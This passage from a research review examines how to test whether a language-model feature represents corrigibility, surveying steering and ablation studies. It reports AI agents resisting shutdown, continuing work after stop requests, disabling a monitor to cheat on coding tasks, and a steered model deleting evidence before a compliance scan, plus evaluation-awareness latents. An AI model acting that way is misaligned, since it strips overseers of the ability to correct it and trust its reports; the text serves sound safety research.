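One remedy is to fine-tune six copies of the original model, each on one scenario family, and compare each with a control matched for format and subject. If one tendency explains the results, the same latent should become more active in all six copies than in their controls. The copies should also gain deference in similar proportions across the families they were not trained on, even if some gain more overall. If training on shutdown mostly increases deference about replacement, while training on monitoring mostly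 increases deference about restricted access, the two have probably taught different things. Steering the original model with the shared latent should also reproduce the common profile. No single latent in GPT-4o did this for misalignment.

The replies in these datasets should also be equally long. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that the apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. A reply that accepts a shutdown can be a few words long, while one that objects usually gives reasons. If length isn't controlled, all six copies might learn to be brief, and a latent for short replies would rise in every one.

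## Intervening on the latent: does it produce deference in every scenario?

Even if training on each of the six scenario families strengthens the same latent, that latent could produce deference in only one or two of them and merely accompany it in the rest. To find out, researchers have to change the latent while the model runs and measure deference separately in each family. Attribution scores can narrow down which latents to test, but they only estimate the effect of such a change.

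The test has four parts:

1. Steer with the latent's direction in every family, in both the original and the trained model.
2. Reset the latent in the trained model to the strength it had before training.
3. Copy the latent's strength from a prompt in one family to a prompt in another.
4. Repeat the steering and the reset on behaviour that should stay the same, such as following ordinary instructions and rejecting a user's false claims.

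If the latent represents one tendency to defer, steering with it should increase deference in every family, including any left out of training. If it is a shared detector, steering the original model should have little effect, because that model has no patches for the detector to trigger.

The fourth part tests for agreeableness. Suppose steering raises acceptance of retraining from 40% to 70%, but also lowers the rate at which the model rejects false claims, such as 7 × 8 = 54, from 90% to 60%. The two changes are equally large, so the latent probably makes the model more agreeable in general. It would also be useful to test how the model responds to shutdown orders from a stranger.

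Without such a test on a corrigibility-trained model, the best evidence comes from refusal, truthfulness, self-correction and emergent misalignment.

### The share of the training effect

To reset a latent to its strength in the original model, the researcher runs both models on the same text. If the latent has strength 0.4 at some token in the original model and 1.9 in the trained one, the researcher subtracts 1.5 times its direction at that token. As the trained model generates its reply, the researcher also runs the original model on that reply to get the baseline for each new token. Setting the latent to zero would be simpler but would also remove the 0.4 that was present before training.

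The rates of deference then give the share of the training effect that the latent carries:

share = (trained − reset) / (trained − original)

Here are invented results for three families:

| Scenario family | Original model | Trained model | After reset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 40% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Retraining | 30% | 80% | 75% | 10% |
| Monitoring | 88% | 90% | 89% | 50% |

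Training raised deference by 50 points for both shutdown and retraining. Resetting the latent removes 40 of those points for shutdown and only 5 for retraining. Training therefore acts through the latent mainly in the shutdown scenarios, however widely the latent fires. Pooling the two families would hide this difference, because the latent would appear to account for 45% of the effect overall.

With 100 independent prompts per condition, the 5-point drop for retraining has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true share could be from zero to a third. Even a third is far below the share for shutdown. The 50% for monitoring is not meaningful, because training changed deference by only two points. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) sensibly reports a ratio only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero.

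The researcher can also use the politeness control instead of the original model as the baseline for both the latent's strength and the rate of deference. The result is then the latent's share of any deference that corrigibility training added beyond the level in the politeness control.

Even if resetting the latent removes a high share of the training effect in all six families, the latent could still be a shared detector, since resetting it would disable every patch that depends on it. To learn more, the researcher can run the reverse experiment, raising the latent in the original model to its trained strength and measuring how much of the training effect appears. If shutdown deference rises only from 40% to 45%, the latent reproduces 10% of the effect, although resetting it removes 80%. The latent's effect must then depend on something else that training changed, which could be a set of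 patches or a single new connection between the latent and compliance.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) applies a similar substitution to attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers put the outputs of fine-tuned heads into the original model and measured how much each contributed to a direction in the activations associated with misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. This suggests that different training sets can act through some of the same components. The experiment measured effects on activations, so a study of corrigibility would also need to count how often the model complied.

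### Steering can hide differences between families

The closest precedent for a family-by-family test is a study of refusal, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). They studied 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, while others were too incomplete to answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated it as human. For each category, they computed a direction from the difference between a model's average activations on that category's prompts and on harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

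Steering with any of these directions had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more often even when the request was harmless. Removing a direction was more selective. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction built from all 11 categories reduced refusal much more broadly. The SAE latents fitted this pattern, with a core set shared by many categories and others specific to a subject or style of refusal.

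A corrigibility latent that increases deference in all six families under steering passes a fairly easy test, because any direction that favours compliance might do the same. Resetting the latent is a harder test. The direction built from all 11 categories also suggests that testing a single latent could miss a general disposition. A latent selected only on shutdown prompts might represent only shutdown, even if a wider group of latents represents deference in general.

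In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of latents matters. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and studied a direction that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then removed either the whole direction or a set of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
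|---|---|
| The whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents aligned with the direction and with a high estimated effect on the answer | 12.1% |
| The 16 latents most aligned with the direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% |

Removing the 16 most aligned latents changed about half as many answers as removing the set above them in the table, even though the 16 accounted for more of the activations' length (13.9% against 5.7%). A bigger disturbance therefore doesn't explain the other set's larger effect. The model also kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the ablations had not simply broken it.

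The effect also varied by subject when Tiwari and colleagues tested the more effective set on 12 categories of statement. Removing the set changed 24.3% of answers in one category and none in two others. They suggest that in those two categories, the model's preference for its original answer was too strong for a small change to reverse. The same could happen with monitoring if a model is nearly certain to leave its log on. Researchers should therefore record how much the probability of deferring changes, as well as how often the response changes.

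### Copying a strength between families

Steering uses a strength that the researcher picks, but copying uses one that occurred naturally on another prompt. Suppose the trained model accepts a shutdown notice but argues with a monitoring notice. At the last token before the reply, the latent has strength 6 on the shutdown prompt and 2 on the monitoring prompt. The researcher copies the first value over, raising the latent to 6 on the monitoring prompt.

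If the latent represents a tendency to defer, the model should become more willing to leave the logging on. If it represents shutdown specifically, the model might offer to end its session instead. If it represents a topic, neither change should occur. In a second test, lowering the latent to 2 on the shutdown prompt should make the model less deferential if the latent represents a tendency to defer.

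*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) uses copying to study a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level internal state. In Sudoku, replacing the high-level state with one from another puzzle shifted the answer towards the other puzzle's constraints. In mazes, copying the high-level state did little until the final step, while copying the low-level state from the fourth step onward cut the rate of valid paths by 43% to 56%. The same kind of state can therefore play different roles in different tasks.

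This is only a loose guide to language models. The two tasks used separately trained networks, and Rodrigues and Kang copied whole states, which hold far more information than the strength of one latent. If copying one latent between oversight prompts had no effect, the model might still represent deference in a larger part of its activations.

### Does steering use the model's normal computation?

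Steering can push activations outside their usual range, so the resulting deference might come from computation that never happens in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a model that are inactive on natural inputs but influence behaviour under an intervention.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered Gemma 3 4B with 50 random directions at each of three layers, using strengths typical of the latents they were studying. Depending on the layer, 20 to 36 of the 50 directions changed the model's writing in a consistent way. None made role-play characters behave like an AI assistant, whereas several of the latents did. A test of corrigibility that uses random directions as a control should therefore count changes in deference rather than any change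 in the output.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers another check for general disruption. Its interventions on Gemma 3 kept activations close to their natural range of variation, and a comparable shift at the next token had a markedly different effect on the confidence the model expressed. General disruption would not easily explain that difference.

However, an intervention that stays close to normal activations may still work through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added such pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then changed the models' activations to switch their choice of pronoun, for example from "he" to "she". On this task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to normal activations than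 other successful interventions did.

In their better test, Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later-layer neuron's activity in ordinary runs that gave the same answer, then repeated the intervention while holding the neurons within those ranges. If the preference for the new answer shrank, it had depended on abnormal activity. In models without planted pathways, abnormal activity contributed more than a typical margin of preference in at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions.

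That figure is reassuring only for some kinds of pathway. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the successes that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used an abnormal combination of individually normal values. Choosing a pronoun or verb ending is also much simpler than deciding whether to accept retraining.

Directions optimised for their effect deserve more suspicion. Liu and Chen used gradient descent to find directions that changed the pronoun in models with the more detectable kinds of planted pathway. Between 81% and 100% of the successes came mainly through those pathways. Testing 1,000 latents and keeping the one that steers best is a milder form of the same search.

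Researchers could repeat Liu and Chen's check for deference, using neuron ranges from prompts where the model defers without steering. Resetting and copying avoid part of the problem because they use strengths that occur naturally, although a strength that is normal for one prompt may be unusual for another. To check steering, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales the steering vector to match the natural difference in activations between two prompts, then tests whether steering still works.

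### Backup pathways

A low share can also mislead, because the model may have another way to produce the same behaviour. Danilov and colleagues say that ablating one latent tends to understate its role because feature splitting can leave other latents that carry the same representation, and because the model may recover the information from other tokens. In a preliminary check, they found that ablating a single latent rarely changed a behaviour they had already associated with it.

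For this reason, they steer in both directions instead, but steering cannot measure how much the model relies on a latent. Resetting several latents together is a better remedy. Suppose either of two latents is enough to produce deference about retraining. Resetting only one would remove almost none of the effect, while resetting both would remove nearly 100% of it. If resetting each alone removed 10% and resetting both removed 20%, most of the effect would come from something other than these two latents.

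The 10% share for retraining in the invented example could therefore reflect a backup that works in retraining scenarios but not in shutdown ones. But removing a larger group of latents does not always change more answers. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more latents that ranked highly on both of their measures, the share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 latents, then fell to 10% with 126. The lowest-ranked latents pushed answers in the opposite direction.

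In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards irrelevant topics. The model sometimes broke off with words like "wait, that's not right" and tried again. Setting 26 latents connected with self-correction to zero cut the rate of explicit self-correction by 25%, from 7.4% of responses to 5.5%. Zeroing random latents matched for frequency and strength produced no reduction. The 26 latents evidently contribute to self-correction, but about three-quarters of it remained without them.

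This behaviour also complicates steering tests, because a model may partly overcome the steering. Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with under 1% in four smaller models. That is too rare to explain a complete failure of steering, but researchers should judge the whole reply in case the model corrects itself partway through.

### Words without choices

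A latent may make a model sound deferential without making it defer. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic examples of self-correction. As the proportion of these examples increased, the model corrected itself more often under steering, but its corrections were no more likely to improve the answer. They tried only one training method, and another might work better. Still, the result is a reason for a corrigibility test to check whether the session ended, the edits were reversed or the log kept running.

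A latent can also push a model toward one answer, whatever that answer means in context. Of the 90 answers that changed in one of Tiwari and colleagues' tests, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. A supposed corrigibility latent might favour "yes" in the same way, so the test should include prompts to which the deferential answer is "no", such as "I've told you to stop. Will you carry on working?"

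Sometimes a steered model's choice results from the words it has already written. If steering makes a model begin its reply with "Understood, I'll stop", the model may then stop because it is continuing from that sentence. McKenzie and colleagues used a control that would help test for this. They had an unsteered model continue the off-topic openings of steered replies. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, so the text alone was enough to trigger self-correction.

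A researcher could start an unsteered model's reply with "Understood, I'll stop". If deference rose as much as it did under steering, then steering the latent might increase deference only by making the model open with words like these.

### Blocking the latent during training

Researchers can also block a latent during training. If the model then fails to learn a behaviour, learning it probably depends on that latent.

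*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* introduced a method of this kind. The researchers identify directions for an unwanted concept and remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, which also prevents the training signal from passing through those directions. After fine-tuning, the model runs with nothing removed.

Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. Removing directions found by comparing activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning reduced this misalignment 18-fold in a Qwen model and 6-fold in a Mistral model, and both could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples instead were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure coding, so removing the directions did more than limit learning overall.

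Nadaf compared removing a small group of directions during training with removing them afterwards. Nadaf extracted the directions from Qwen2.5 14B before any fine-tuning, by having it process the same replies with the speaker described as either reckless or careful. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. With the directions removed throughout training, the figure was 0.0%. Removing random directions instead gave 27.5%.

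Removing the same directions only after training eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. A direction can therefore matter much more for learning a behaviour than for expressing it later. Training may have given the model other ways to produce the behaviour, or removing the directions afterwards may be a weaker intervention. Nadaf's experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

Removing the directions during training also prevented the narrow behaviour taught by the data. The model's score for giving bad advice in the trained subject fell from 0.902 to zero. This score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it is not independent evidence. Even so, the drop makes it unclear whether the directions were necessary specifically for generalization or for learning to give bad advice at all.

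Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, preserved the narrow behaviour better. They chose 20 latents that could induce misalignment in the original Llama 3.1 8B and reduce it in a misaligned version. Then they fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty for moving those latents in the harmful direction. For a latent that ordinary training would strengthen, the penalty is proportional to the average of

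max(0, *f*_trained − *f*_original)²

It applies only when the latent rises above its original strength, so it works like a reset during training. With latents selected using financial advice, it reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, while performance on the trained tasks fell by about 4%.

The effect weakened and misalignment returned when training continued for more epochs. The researchers found new latents in the same layer that could steer misalignment, and blocking these as well kept it lower. Blocking can therefore identify the mechanism a model tends to learn first, but the model may learn another with further training.

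Removing a direction can also act like steering, because it shifts the activations on every prompt. One of the researchers on the concept-ablation work, in a discussion of it, describes separating this shift from the effect on the training signal. Shifting the activations alone worked almost as well as the full method in one model but did not reduce misalignment in the other. If removing a latent made a model more deferential, the model would have less to learn from training, and the latent could wrongly seem essential. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty largely avoids this problem because it leaves the latent's original strength unchanged.

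To apply this to corrigibility, researchers could train on shutdown only, once normally and once with a penalty that holds the latent at its original strength. Suppose normal training raises shutdown deference from 40% to 90% and retraining deference from 30% to 60%, while training with the latent held raises them to 85% and 33%. The model still learns to accept shutdown, but retraining deference rises by 3 points instead of 30, which suggests that generalization depended mostly on the latent. If neither rate rose much with the latent held, the latent might just be necessary for learning the training examples. A third run that holds random latents would show whether the penalty limits generalization regardless of which latents it holds.

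## Experiments on shutdown and correction behaviour

To run the interventions described so far, researchers need situations in which a model can either defer or resist, and a way to record which it does. Several groups have studied shutdown and correction directly, but each did only part of the work needed.

### Steering vectors from questions about consent

Much of this research uses questions from a 2023 project by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who had language models write tests for many behaviours. A typical corrigibility question asks whether the model would agree to a new goal that conflicts with its current one. According to Davaripour, Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased stated preferences for avoiding shutdown.

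Nina Rimsky and colleagues turned such questions into steering vectors with contrastive activation addition, which they published in 2024. They ran the model on each question with the accepting answer and again with the refusing answer, then averaged the difference in activations over *N* questions:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

Both runs use the same question, so its topic largely cancels out. But anything else that distinguishes accepting from refusing stays in the vector, including agreement in general.

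Two studies from 2025 used SAEs to clean up these vectors. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept only the latents whose activation differed most between the two sets of answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary vector raised the share of corrigible replies by 14 percentage points. The best of four cleaned versions raised it by 18 points, but with 50 test prompts that is a difference of two replies, and two of the other versions raised it by only 10 points. Even the smallest version kept 1,000 latents, so these results cannot show whether any single latent matters.

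*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* used far fewer latents. In Llama 3 8B, 122 latents were more active on the accepting answers, but GPT-4o-mini judged only 14 of them relevant to corrigibility. The researchers subtracted the other 108 from the steering vector and added six relevant latents that the training questions had missed. On 50 open-ended questions, the unsteered model already gave corrigible answers 88% of the time. The ordinary vector lowered this to 86% and the refined one raised it to 98%, although 98% was the best result from 25 combinations of steering strengths.

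One of the 14 latents fires on expressions of agreement in conversation, and GPT-4o-mini judged it relevant to sycophancy as well. The refined vector may therefore have worked partly by making the model more agreeable.

For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on 50 pairs of corrigibility answers, which raised its score to 94%. This is one of the few cases of a language model trained towards corrigible answers, but they did not compare the fine-tuned model's latents with the original's. They noticed that their fine-tuned models tended to answer some open-ended questions as if they were multiple choice, so a before-and-after comparison might have found a latent for the multiple-choice format. That latent would fire in all six scenario families if every test prompt offered options.

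### Agreeing to shutdown and shutting down

A multiple-choice question measures only which option a model prefers. Open-ended questions are more realistic, but they still measure only what a model writes about a shutdown it cannot prevent. One test prompt in the refinement study called the model useless and asked whether it agreed to be turned off. Under the ordinary vector, the model replied that it understood and would stay dormant until someone reactivated it, which the researchers describe as refusing to be turned off. Under the refined vector, the model left the decision to its users and thanked them, but it too promised to remain ready for reactivation, so the two replies differ mainly in tone.

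A corrigibility vector can also have effects that a corrigibility score does not measure. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) added such a vector to Llama 3.1 8B and had a language model rate the corrigibility of its open-ended answers from 0 to 10. The vector raised this score by 1.68 points, but it also raised the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers by 18.35 percentage points.

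They then found a direction *r*, of length 1, to remove from the vector:

*v*\* = *v* − (*r* · *v*) *r*

*r* was optimised to restore refusals of harmful requests while limiting both changes to the steered answers and refusals of harmless requests. With the corrected vector, attacks succeeded only 1.57 points more often than in the unsteered model, and the corrigibility score was still 1.75 points higher. Stated corrigibility therefore did not depend on willingness to help with harmful requests, even though the original vector produced both.

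This is weak evidence against the broader-trait explanation, because the procedure preserved the steered answers and so would have preserved any agreeable wording in them. It is also unclear whether the original vector weakened refusal by making the model more compliant. Subtracting the vectors also made Llama easier to attack under five of seven conditions, averaged over corrigibility and two other behaviours, so part of the damage may come from disturbing the model in either direction.

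### Shutdown choices in a small Qwen model

Davaripour gave Qwen3.5 0.8B a choice between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP, which accepts its shutdown. He derived a steering direction from 24 training scenarios by calculating how a small change in the activations at layer 10 would affect the model's preference:

*g* = ∇ₕ (*z*_KEEP − *z*_STOP)

Here *h* is the activation list and *z* is the model's raw score for each answer. Averaging *g* over the scenarios gives a direction that favours KEEP, so subtracting it should favour STOP. His procedure steers selectively:

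1. A classifier decides whether the prompt concerns shutdown.
2. If it does and the model prefers KEEP, the procedure tries five strengths, from 1% to 20% of the activations' length, starting with the smallest.
3. It keeps the first strength that switches the answer to STOP without moving much probability away from the two valid answers. If none works, the original answer stands.

The effect barely transferred to new kinds of scenario. Steering switched the model's answer from KEEP to STOP on two of the 84 held-out prompts that the classifier caught and on which the model preferred KEEP. This raised the share of STOP answers across all held-out shutdown prompts from 39.6% to 40.6%. In both cases the model already chose STOP when the two options appeared in the opposite order, so it had no firm preference for KEEP.

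Steering changed none of the answers on 96 control scenarios without a shutdown, but only eight of them passed the classifier and reached the steering stage. Davaripour also notes that the study lacks a baseline with the same number of attempts. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the steering direction from the benefit of trying five strengths.

Steering switched four answers across the held-out set and an earlier validation set, all to prompts about shutting down the model itself rather than another process. If each of the 123 eligible prompts had been equally likely to switch, all four would concern the model's own shutdown about 3% of the time. For the two held-out switches alone, the figure is 15%. This is weak evidence that the direction matters more when the model itself is being shut down.

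That pattern could reflect self-preservation, a tendency of the model to keep itself running. It could also arise because the direction has more influence whenever a prompt is about the model. The study does not test which explanation is correct. A researcher could find out by using choices that concern the model but do not threaten its operation, such as whether to accept a new name.

### Interrupting an agent at work

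ShutdownMod records an agent's next action after a request to stop. Biyani and colleagues cut off a recorded coding session at one of ten sampled points and insert the request. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Carrying on with the task counts as non-compliance, even though the researchers block its commands from running.

The results show why a model's wording is a poor measure of deference. On the two coding benchmarks, 71% to 83% of non-compliant responses contained no formal refusal or postponement, and most just issued another command. In replays of real developers' conversations, the model agreed to stop in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses but chose the action for postponing.

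Authority also affects compliance. When the researchers removed the signature check, Qwen 3.8 27B's non-compliance on the Terminal-Bench tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23.0%. They also planted stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working, where obeying would be a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. Gemini's 4.0% non-compliance with genuine unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench may therefore partly reflect a readiness to obey any stop request, whatever its source. Planted requests would be a good way to test whether a corrigibility latent represents deference to overseers or something more indiscriminate.

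ShutdownMod could also supply matched cases for studying a latent. Qwen failed about 350 of its 3,000 signed Terminal-Bench tests, so a researcher could compare the latent's strength just before compliant and non-compliant responses. The comparison would need to account for the reasons agents gave for not complying. Across all seven models, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, and most of those cases came from Qwen. A latent that was weaker in these cases might track trust in the message rather than willingness to defer.

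The replayed developer conversations are the best starting material because they look least like tests. Two judge models rated the probability that they were evaluations at 0.79 on average, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 for the benchmark sessions. Because the method keeps the request separate from the task, researchers could also insert a retraining notice or a withdrawal of access at the same points.

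### Rewarding an agent for accepting updates

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could pass their test by manipulating its operator into never requesting a shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation*, by contrast, lets agents interfere before a shutdown request is made. In one grid world, the agent's path to its target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests.

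Suppose the direct path is worth 10, the detour to the button lowers that to 9, and the tile triggers a request half the time. An agent that must accept requests expects 5 from the direct path and 9 from the detour, so it presses the button. The transformation replaces the reward with

*R*_C = *Q*(*a*, reject) + δ*i*

where *Q*(*a*, reject) is the value of action *a* if the agent can reject updates at no cost, *i* is 1 if it accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them, and δ is a small bonus. With δ at 0.1, taking the direct path and accepting requests is worth 10.1, more than any other option. The agent has no reason to press the button or to provoke a shutdown.

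In the experiment, the agent had to disable an unauthorised shutdown tile but leave an authorised one working. Agents trained with the transformed reward usually did both, while agents trained under four other schemes almost never did. In another grid world, where an update changed the agent's goal, a large bonus for receiving updates worked about as well as the transformed reward.

The study also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Given the option, they disabled the monitor 73.4% of the time. When the prompt described the corrigible version of the goal, that rate fell to 1.0%, but they still cheated 92.2% of the time.

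Accepting oversight and behaving well can therefore occur separately in this setting, which makes it useful for testing the broader-trait explanation. Steering with a latent for good behaviour in general should reduce both cheating and tampering with the monitor, while a latent for deference might affect only the tampering.

### Training data without shutdown vocabulary

If training conversations strengthen a latent but never mention shutdown, the latent cannot have learned the word from them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) produced data of roughly this kind, but for resistance instead of deference. They searched for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model in ways a reader would not expect, and resisting shutdown was one of eight target behaviours. Each dataset had about 150 prompts and replies.

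For that behaviour, the researchers barred 32 words and phrases, including "shut down", "pull the plug" and "survival". After fine-tuning Qwen3 1.7B on each dataset, they tested it with 80 prompts, most of them notices of shutdown, suspension or replacement. A judge model scored the replies for pleading, bargaining, delaying and similar resistance. For every target behaviour, the search found at least 517 datasets that raised it above the original model's level. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

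The ban on shutdown words was incomplete. One of the four search methods only told the model writing the data to avoid them and removed nothing afterwards. The other three filtered only exact matches, so they would miss "terminating" and "turning off". The list of banned words also omits "retired" and "replaced", which appear in the test prompts. A study of corrigibility should filter by word stem and include the vocabulary of all six families.

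In a sample of 64 datasets, 67% increased the model's resistance to shutdown when used for fine-tuning, though only eight targeted shutdown. Ye and colleagues believe that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with shutdown prompts, which the original model often answered with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. This is another reason to include a control fine-tune.

For corrigibility, filtering ordinary conversations about accepting correction would be better than searching for surprising datasets, because data with no visible connection to oversight is more likely to have its effect through a broad trait such as agreeableness.

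### Combining the parts

| Study | What the researchers trained | What they examined inside the model | Scenario families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | No change to the language model | SAE latents | Retraining, shutdown |
| *Enhancing LLM Steering* | A comparison model, on 50 pairs of answers | SAE latents, but not in the comparison model | Retraining, shutdown |
| Li and Kasneci | A correction to the steering vector | Activation directions | Retraining |
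| Davaripour | A shutdown classifier | Activations at three layers | Shutdown |
| Biyani and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | Shutdown |
| *Corrigibility Transformation* | Grid-world agents | Nothing | Shutdown, retraining, monitoring |
| Ye and colleagues | Small language models, towards resistance | Nothing | Shutdown, replacement |

None of these studies covers correction during a task or restricted access, so researchers would have to write those scenarios. They would also need an open-weight model that resists often enough for training to make a visible difference. If Qwen 3.8 27B's non-compliance rate started at 11.7%, as on Terminal-Bench, they would need about 360 independent tests of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved it. If it started at 0.9%, as on the other benchmark, they would need about 5,200. They could first train a compliant model to resist,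 using data like Ye and colleagues', but corrigibility training might then just undo that training.

They would next fine-tune this model on filtered correction conversations, train the control models alongside it, and use some of the families to select a latent. For the remaining families, they would insert oversight notices into recorded agent sessions and apply the two-by-two wording test. They would measure how much of the training effect the latent accounts for in these families, based on what the agent does rather than what it writes.

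Each family should also include a planted request from someone without authority and a chance to disable the channel that delivers genuine requests. If the latent represents one disposition to defer to overseers, strengthening it should make the agent accept genuine requests more often and disable the channel less often, without making it obey the planted ones.

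## Audits of production models: when the shared feature is recognition of a test

Planted requests and a switch for the shutdown channel make an experiment more thorough, but also easier to recognize as one. An agent doing ordinary work rarely gets a message that a newer model will replace it that night and then comes across unguarded logs. A model that recognizes the setup as contrived may treat the whole scenario as a test.

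Rewording or translating the prompts doesn't remove this confound, because the plot stays the same. A latent for "this situation is staged" could fire on shutdown, retraining and monitoring prompts in any wording or language. It would seldom fire on a control prompt such as a notice about a steelworks, which gives the model nothing to resist, so its lift over the controls could be high in all six families. It might also pass the intervention tests. If a model defers more when it recognises a test, steering with this latent would raise deference in every family, and resetting it would lower it. But that deference would depend on the situation looking staged, and might disappear in deployment.

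### The latents that grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic found latents much like this in one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the SAE worked about as well on other snapshots. Then they compared an early snapshot with the final model on several sets of prompts and ranked latents by how much their average activation per token rose.

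Four of the sets tempted the model to misbehave. One set, the "honeypots", contained computer-generated scenarios in which an agent could gain from a bad action, and some involved replacement or an upcoming compliance scan. The other three concerned blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. The table shows where four latents ranked among those that rose most. A dash means the latent ranked outside the top ten.

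| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes | Sycophancy | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | – | – |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 | – | – |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – | – | – |

The first latent has the profile a corrigibility researcher would look for, and a careless one might have mislabelled it "integrity". It grew stronger in all four kinds of temptation and is not in the top ten of either comparison set, and the final model behaved well in the scenarios where it grew.

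Anthropic's researchers interpreted the latents from the text that activates them and the tokens they promote. The first fires on false statements and invented terms, and promotes "fake" and "fraud". The second fires on boilerplate and nonsense, and promotes "lorem", from the standard placeholder text. Neither obviously represents "I am being tested". The researchers inferred the connection to test recognition from where the latents fired and from the model's growing tendency to remark that a scenario was a test. On the honeypots, they measured the latents only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks cannot explain the rise in activation there.

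The comparison covers most of post-training and has no control fine-tune, so it cannot show which part of the training strengthened these latents. Anthropic did train on scenarios that closely resemble the honeypots, which may have contributed. A model that sees many such scenarios can learn what they look like as well as how to behave in them, and training on invented shutdown notices could have the same side effect. Some changes do suggest a real improvement, because two latents that became less active on the misbehaviour tests represent sinister, mystical AI characters and jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs.

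### Suppressing the recognition

The researchers next suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, by steering against each at every token. Ten were SAE latents: the four in the table and six more, for subjects such as fantasy and living in a simulation. The other four came from contrasting prompts. One was the difference between the activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

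| Prompts | Normal model remarks on a test | Normal model misbehaves | Misbehaviour under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 on research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 chosen latents made the model mention a test less often. Ten random latents applied at the same strength reduced these mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results. But the random latents matched the chosen ones only in strength. A stricter control would have used other latents that training had also strengthened on these prompts, such as one for colons in JSON files.

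The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots, so the most effective suppression undid roughly three-quarters of the newer model's advantage. On research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, suppression undid only a small part. Anthropic notes that Sonnet 4.5 never became worse than Sonnet 4, but the honeypot sample is too small to be sure, because eight failures in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 15%. That result is also the highest of 14, so it is probably an overestimate.

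In one honeypot, a compliance scan was about to expose the model's misconduct, and the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log entry. The normal model refused, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic suppressed a direction for "testing", the model deleted the evidence. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when it never mentions the test. However, the steered model did not reason about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

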